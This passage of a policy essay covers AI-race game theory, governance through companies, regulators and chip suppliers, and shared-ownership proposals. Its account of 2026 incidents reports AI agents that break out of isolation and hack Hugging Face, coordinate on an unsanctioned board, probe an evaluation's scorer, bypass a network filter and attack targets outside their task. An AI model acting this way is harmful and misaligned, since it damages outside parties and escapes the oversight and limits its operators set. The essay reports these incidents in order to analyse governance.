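Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot react to being behind or to having a rival close behind it. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the parameters. With low enmity and low μ, as in the lower half of the table, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own strength. When μ is high, it is safer for each team to know only its own strength, because a weak team then wins only if all its rivals are also weak, which is rare, whereas the two best teams are often close together.

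For the same reason, adding teams sometimes lowers the danger, though it usually raises it. If each team knows only its own capability, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and their result depends on the race happening only once. The result therefore does not show that states should hide their AI programmes from each other.

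### Races that last longer than one move

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with a series of rounds, in which teams also earn money from selling AI products. Unsafe teams develop faster and take a larger share of the market, but in any round they may be found out, and then their products earn nothing. Suppose two teams compete for a market worth 12 a round, safety costs 1, and an unsafe team is twice as fast. If both are safe, each earns 5. If only one is unsafe, it earns 8 when it escapes detection, so on average it earns less than it would by being safe once the chance of detection exceeds 37.5 per cent. A prize for finishing first, which this example leaves out, would raise that threshold.

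In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms that can change speed at any moment. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, and that a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety research allows. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium if disaster is unlikely, and pacing is the only one if disaster is very likely. In between, both are equilibria, so the firms may race even though they would both prefer to pace.

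Suppose, as a simplified case, that both firms' profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if they race and 2 per cent if they pace. If the hazard from racing is constant, both are better off pacing once that hazard exceeds 2 per cent a year, which is the growth they give up by pacing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not guarantee it. Under some assumptions, the racing equilibrium survives even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

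Information about rivals makes the race safer here, not more dangerous as in the 2013 model. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a cheat can build up a large lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit. In a single-move race, a team that learns it is behind can only respond by cutting its own safety. Over a longer race, it can also slow down when its rival does and speed up when its rival cheats. Governments competing over AI can respond to each other in this way, at least until very near the end of the race, so the later models are a better guide to whether they should be open with each other.

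### How much of the race is free-riding?

Free-riding and the desire to win call for different remedies, so it would help to know how much each contributes to racing. Gan (2026) tried to separate them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

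Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates (the free-riding problem) and improves its odds of winning the commercial prize by speeding up. According to Gan, the contest for the prize accounts on average for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, and free-riding accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent and free-riding for the larger share.

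These shares are not very reliable. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. He also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. Any other reason for their haste, such as overconfidence, would therefore be counted as part of the contest.

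Gan's results on restraint do not depend on the exact split. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule bound everyone. Audits also have a limited effect. The White House Accord provides for them but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model each laboratory would still gain just as much from speeding up.

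Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, whereas in Gan's they obtain their rivals' discoveries, which removes the prize. Gan acknowledges that this is an ideal case, since real laboratories publish late and keep some work private. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, so a government worried about a foreign military would be unlikely to allow such openness.

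### When states disagree about the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which every team knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster. States don't know this, but they might still race if they did. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

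*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a rational government could decide to race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that puts national survival first will build. The same government would hold back if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent, so changing its beliefs about China would be as effective in stopping it as changing its beliefs about the technology.

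### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The popular argument for racing is that we would like to stop, but then someone worse would build superintelligence. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner will hunt rabbits instead.

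Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, the hawks' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that winning alone would still be much less attractive than it sounds. The prospect of that advantage would give a nuclear-armed rival reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would be catastrophic for its makers too, and even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy.

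In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should also hold back if 10q is greater than 2q + (1 − q), which means q is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even very imperfect verification could be good enough. But the result depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice however much a state trusted its rival.

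*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats that payoff as an open question. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below one-half, of getting there first. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

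For example, if A − B is 100 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 30. If the harm from the shared danger is 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 40, restraint is stable. The model assumes that both countries assess the danger alike. If one estimates the harm at 40 and the other at 20, the optimist will accelerate. The pessimist would have held back if the other had, but it will follow because the danger now exists anyway and holding back would only reduce its chance of being first.

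Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn interim returns until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the interim returns then make up more of what is at stake. If those returns are large, cooperation can survive even when the final prize would tempt a country to cheat. The temptation grows as AGI comes closer, which suggests that states should agree on the terms of restraint early.

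*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable over a wide range of risk. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if no disaster follows, so mutual safety is stable only if the risk of disaster is above about 51 per cent. Mutual recklessness is stable up to about 92 per cent, because the only safe player in a race earns just 5.4. These thresholds come from invented payoffs, but they suggest that even players who know the danger is grave can remain stuck in a race.

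Analysts of US–China competition still disagree about which game describes it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes global AI competition as closer to a stag hunt, in which the reward for cooperating includes avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as reckless military use of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

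Others doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy each advance, just as the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months. If a lead is that short-lived, winning is worth less and countries have less reason to race. In the 2013 model, however, a leader cuts safety most when a rival is close behind, so a narrow gap may also make a race more dangerous.

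According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government appears so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, it could create the competitor it fears, because Chinese leaders who see an American project may decide they need their own.

States that distrust each other will race in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so observing a race does not settle which game they are in. The games differ only in what a state would do if it were confident that its rival had stopped, which nobody has been able to observe. The stag hunt seems the better description if superintelligence is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman assume, but leaders who expect to control it could reasonably see a prisoner's dilemma, and the two governments may not see the same game.

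An institution that only reassures states about each other would work in a stag hunt but fail in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is safer to reduce the reward for cheating as well. In the example where A − B is 100, x is 0.2 and the danger is a loss of 20, suppose the winner had to hand over 17 units of its prize to the loser. The gap between winning and losing would shrink from 100 to 66. The gain from accelerating alone would fall from 30 to 19.8, which is less than the loss of 20, so restraint would become stable. However, it would be difficult to make a country that had just won the race keep its promise to share the prize.

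## Governing through companies, regulators and chip suppliers

A government that wants to make racing less attractive has to act through organisations it does not run. It usually lacks the engineers to judge a frontier model, the staff to inspect data centres abroad and legal authority over foreign developers. Companies, regulators and chip suppliers have some of what it lacks, but they have their own interests.

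### The governor's dilemma

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl set out the general theory of governing through intermediaries in *Competence versus control*. Besides expertise and reach, an intermediary may supply credibility or legitimacy that the governor lacks. Principal–agent theory, the usual approach, holds that intermediaries are hard to control because they know things the governor doesn't and can use them to evade control. Abbott and colleagues think the deeper difficulty is power. A competent intermediary can greatly help the governor or cause it serious trouble, so it has leverage even if the governor can see everything it does. Tight control reduces that leverage but also makes the intermediary less useful, and may leave it unable to do the job. If the governor puts competence first, it may get a capable intermediary that does something other than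 what the governor wants.

The governor can grant authority to an intermediary or enlist one that already has authority of its own. It can also keep the power to command the intermediary or leave it free. These choices produce four forms of indirect governance:

- In delegation, the governor grants authority and keeps command. The US Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose tasks it sets.
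- In trusteeship, the governor grants authority and then keeps its distance, so that others will trust the intermediary's judgement. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI. A former UN diplomat told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that governments cannot review the panel's role until 2027 or 2028.
- In co-optation, the governor enlists an existing body and commands it. US export rules make chip sellers investigate their customers.
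- In orchestration, the governor enlists an existing body and relies on persuasion, support or reputation. The White House Accord, which AI companies signed voluntarily, is an example.

CAISI has already had trouble balancing competence and control. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Someone from a leading laboratory brings knowledge that few officials have, but the government evidently kept tight control of the post. CAISI has no such control over the laboratories and evaluates their models before release under agreements with them.

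AI also complicates the theory because a developer is often both the intermediary and the target. A government that asks a company to police itself relies on the organisation whose behaviour it wants to change.

### What companies can promise

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else and can stop a training run immediately. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model shows those capabilities. But each company writes its own framework and can change it.

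In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with this exception offers the least protection when rivals are close together, which is when leaders in the 2013 race model take the greatest risks.

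Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the general idea of pacing, but Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details.

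An evaluator embedded in a company can notice a problem during training, while an auditor who receives only the finished model might find it too late. But the company decides what the evaluator sees and how long they stay, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has reason to soften criticism. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by appointing the evaluators itself and giving them the right to report to it without the company's consent.

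### The White House Accord

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

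Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord created no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

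CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which were announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind, but a company that misses one breaks no law, because the Accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

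Four layers also protect less than they appear to. Suppose each would miss 30 per cent of serious problems. If they failed independently, all four would miss only 0.3^4, or about 0.8 per cent. But the internal team, the auditor and the board committee may all depend on measurements from the company's own engineers. If the engineers never measure the dangerous behaviour, the other layers are likely to miss it too, and the share that all four miss could be close to 30 per cent. An auditor who runs separate tests adds much more protection than one who reviews the company's paperwork, and the Accord's wording permits either.

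The government's own role is hard for outsiders to judge. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August the leading companies met officials at the White House to settle how frontier rules would work. The government is keeping those rules private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Secrecy can protect details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a company has followed the rules.

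Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and says the task force is considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). In one case he cited, Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Mandatory reporting would help most with incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet, since voluntary disclosure is least likely to reveal them. Clayton's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

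### How companies behaved in 2026

The most serious test of the companies' willingness to restrain themselves came between July and September. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). As the developer, OpenAI should have been the best-informed intermediary.

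METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Other developers besides OpenAI had similar problems. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

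OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing that post.

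OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The shelved release is the best evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, since the model was nearly finished and OpenAI's rivals were still releasing theirs.

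OpenAI and Anthropic chose these pauses, set their scope and decided when to end them. Outsiders could investigate but had no power to intervene. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), more than three weeks after the release began. The public version has safeguards that the tested one lacked, so the result doesn't prove that the release was a mistake. But even a competent evaluator like the institute could only warn OpenAI, because it had no authority to delay the release.

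While OpenAI held back, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, on 30 September. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. This fits Gan's result that when one laboratory slows, its rivals slow only partly.

The companies paused after specific failures that had embarrassed them and might have exposed them to legal claims. Nothing that year shows that a company would wait for many months because of a forecast while a rival caught up. Anthropic had removed its written promise to do something similar before the incidents began.

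### National and regional regulators

Regulators, unlike auditors, can compel a company to act. The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

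These powers extend to American developers because they sell in Europe. They are weaker against a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use outside Europe. The 2026 incidents involved models in training and testing. A company could also withhold a product from Europe and keep developing it at home. The Commission answers to European governments and legislators, who can change its mandate. In July 2026 they postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

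US states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and in New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027.

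This approach suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. It also lets a company obey the law with a weak framework, as long as the company follows it and describes it honestly. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, so it has much more reason to take a European order seriously.

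Mandatory audits would help only if competent auditors existed. A legislature that ordered audits now might get reports from firms that do not know what to test. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* for presenting its requirements as a list, when the audits, risk evaluations and transparency reports depend on other steps that have to come first.

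Regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge, but an official who hopes for a job at a laboratory may hesitate to offend it. State regulators also depend on the federal government leaving state laws in place. A 2026 White House proposal would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), although Congress had not enacted it by July.

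### The chip supply chain

Chip suppliers can deny developers the chips they need without understanding the developers' models. Few companies can design or make the most advanced AI chips, and much of the technology they use is American, so the US government can regulate sales even between foreign parties. This is co-optation because the government can punish suppliers that disobey.

For years the controls covered chip shipments but did not fully cover chip rentals. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had become a top customer of American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

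A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would take more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The limit is therefore low enough to hinder a large training run. But it applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, which would be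 less useful for training a model than for running copies of it.

Chip suppliers have to investigate who will use their chips. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. This is a clever way to deal with suppliers that would rather not know. But suppliers lose money on every sale they refuse, and customers can hide behind shell companies. The US government has reportedly wanted to put one Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, on a list of restricted firms.

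The government that commands the suppliers may also have other priorities. After trade talks with China in 2025, the US suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half-owned by restricted firms, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The November 2026 rule itself removed licensing requirements for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as part of the repeal of a Biden-era rule that had never been enforced. A rival that obtained the weights, by theft or export, would not need the chips required to train its own model.

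Washington has tried to bring other countries into this system through Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025. Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) says the coalition covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and logistics. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and decided to create working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed subjects for these groups, including supply-chain cooperation and AI security.

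The declaration commits its signatories to cooperate in enforcing their own policies, so its effect depends on those policies. The original signatories did not include the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, or Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* relays a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to join within days.

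The day after the signing, Washington released the new chip rule, which required licenses for shipments to Singapore and the Emirates and disadvantaged Israeli chip designers. Such restrictions give partners a reason to look for other suppliers, so a government that uses its control of chips too freely may gradually lose that control.

These controls also do little to slow AI development in the countries that impose them, since they are meant to keep advanced computing away from rivals. The declaration does not name China, but *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that it refers to "hostile actors" and that China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". Chip controls could lengthen the leader's lead, but they could also increase the enmity that drives the race. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leader uses the extra time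 for safety work.

### Choosing among the intermediaries

The intermediaries differ most in how quickly they can act and whether anyone can make them act. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model in training has learned to escape its test environment. The laboratory's engineers can stop the run within minutes. An embedded evaluator might learn of the problem the same day, but can only argue for a halt. A regulator can order a halt, but it first has to hear about the problem, understand it and follow its legal procedures. A chip supplier can refuse the next shipment, but the laboratory can still use the chips it has already installed.

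| Intermediary | What it does best | Who can command it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Stops dangerous work at once | Its board and host government | Rewrites its promises when rivals are close |
| Outside evaluator | Finds what the company missed | Whoever appoints and pays it | Loses access or has no power to act |
| Regulator | Compels disclosure, changes or withdrawal | Its legislature or government | Arrives late or lacks expertise |
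| Chip supplier | Withholds computing power | Governments that control its technology | Overlooks evasion or loses customers |

A sensible design would give each task to an intermediary that can do it and have another body check the result. Companies would keep the duty to stop dangerous work, since nobody else can act fast enough. Evaluators would answer to a regulator, which could extend a pause that a company wanted to end. Developers who ignored the regulator could lose access to chips, a threat that requires some way of tracking where computing power goes. If all leading developers were bound by the same rule on pauses, the most careful company would not have to stop alone.

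Critics can reply that this only moves the control problem. A government that cannot supervise a laboratory now has to supervise an auditor, a regulator and a chip company, any of which may be captured or deceived. Abbott and colleagues' theory supports the objection, because it implies that any intermediary capable enough to be useful will be hard to control.

Still, moving a problem to intermediaries can make it smaller. A government can watch a few chip makers more easily than every developer who might buy from them, and it can replace an auditor more easily than the only company that understands a model. Intermediaries with different interests are also less likely to fail in the same way, unless they all rely on the same information.

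The objection is stronger when it concerns the governor. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that other countries would continue. Better auditors would not change a policy the government has deliberately chosen. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow or stop AI development lies with a few AI companies and the governments that host them. Most other countries cannot command any of these intermediaries. They could set conditions for access to their markets, as the European Union does, or try to buy stakes in the companies.

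## Governing through shared ownership

A country that loses the race to AGI has little reason to trust the winner's promise to share the proceeds. Shares in the winning company would be a better guarantee, because the loser would own them before anyone had won. Bostrom builds his model of open global investment (OGI) partly on this idea. He considers the model close to the status quo, but with wider ownership and firmer guarantees, and he does not claim to be strongly convinced of it.

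### The five elements of OGI

Under OGI, one or more companies develop AGI on five conditions:

- They are widely open to shareholders from around the world.
- Legal and practical safeguards make it hard for any government to expropriate them, meaning to seize the company or its profits.
- They have stronger corporate governance than other large companies, such as a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight.
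- They work within a government's rules for responsible AI development, or in partnership with that government.
- International agreements add further protection wherever states can agree on it.

The model has a single-company version, OGI-1, and a many-company version, OGI-N. In OGI-1, the host government helps one firm, "AGI Corp", get far ahead. The government might offer subsidies and tax breaks, restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, or waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp can buy its rivals. OGI-N leaves out this favouritism and is closer to how the industry works now.

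Bostrom does not choose between a single company and competing ones. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If a superintelligence might pursue goals its makers never intended, a single company has the advantage that it could more easily pause for safety work. But a company with a protected lead would also be the most tempting to seize and the most dangerous to leave under a few people's control.

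The host country does not have to be the United States. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that investors have weaker legal protection in China, Bostrom answered that a Chinese version of OGI would by definition have to protect them reliably. In his view, weak property rights make a Chinese OGI less likely but don't make it less desirable.

### How foreign governments would gain influence

Bostrom lists six ways a foreign government could influence an American AI developer. It could buy shares, which bring votes and part of the profits. It could regulate AI products on its own territory and shut out companies that disobeyed. If the developer was a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit, the government could sue in American courts when the company neglected that purpose. It could put diplomatic or economic pressure on Washington, or invoke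 any international agreement that covered the company. As a last resort, it could seize data centres on its own soil if the United States broke its commitments.

Foreign governments can already regulate their markets and lobby Washington, so OGI mainly adds the chance to own shares. This matters most to small countries, which gain little by threatening to close their markets but can buy shares through their sovereign wealth funds on the same terms as anyone else. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to a high limit such as 20 per cent for any one country.

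### Shared profits without shared control

Companies can issue classes of shares with different voting rights. Bostrom illustrates this with classes that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. Anyone in the world might buy class A, while classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive class C shares. Suppose that 80 per cent of the shares are in class A, 15 per cent in class B and 5 per cent in class C, and that every share earns the same profit:

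| Class | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 1.5% |
| B | 10 | 15% | 2.9% |
| C | 1,000 | 5% | 95.6% |

Every 100 shares carry 5,230 votes (80 + 150 + 5,000), and 5,000 of them belong to class C. Class C holders would have a majority of the votes even if their class made up 0.25 per cent of all shares.

To stop one country from taking control, Bostrom's 20 per cent limit would therefore have to apply to votes rather than shares. A country that owned a quarter of class A would have 20 per cent of the company but only 0.4 per cent of the votes, while a country that owned all of classes B and C would have the same stake and over 98 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely spread. He also suggests that Washington could offer other countries the right to buy class C shares in return for cooperation,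 such as help with export controls.

### AI companies on the stock market in 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were already public. OpenAI was still private, although Axios had expected it to publish a prospectus before Anthropic set its share price (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

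In 2025 Bostrom thought that companies might avoid listing their shares because they would have to disclose sensitive information and could lose control to outside investors. He also noted that few private investors could supply hundreds of billions of dollars. The Tech Portal reports in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic raised money from the public without giving up control.

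At the offer price, the shares Anthropic sold were about 7 per cent of those outstanding. It set aside up to a fifth of them for small investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, so these investors could buy at most about 1.5 per cent of the company in the offering. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, elect four of the seven directors. Technology companies, including Taiwan's TSMC, bought a further $26 billion of shares, which have no votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the trust to run the company only once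 enough founders have left.

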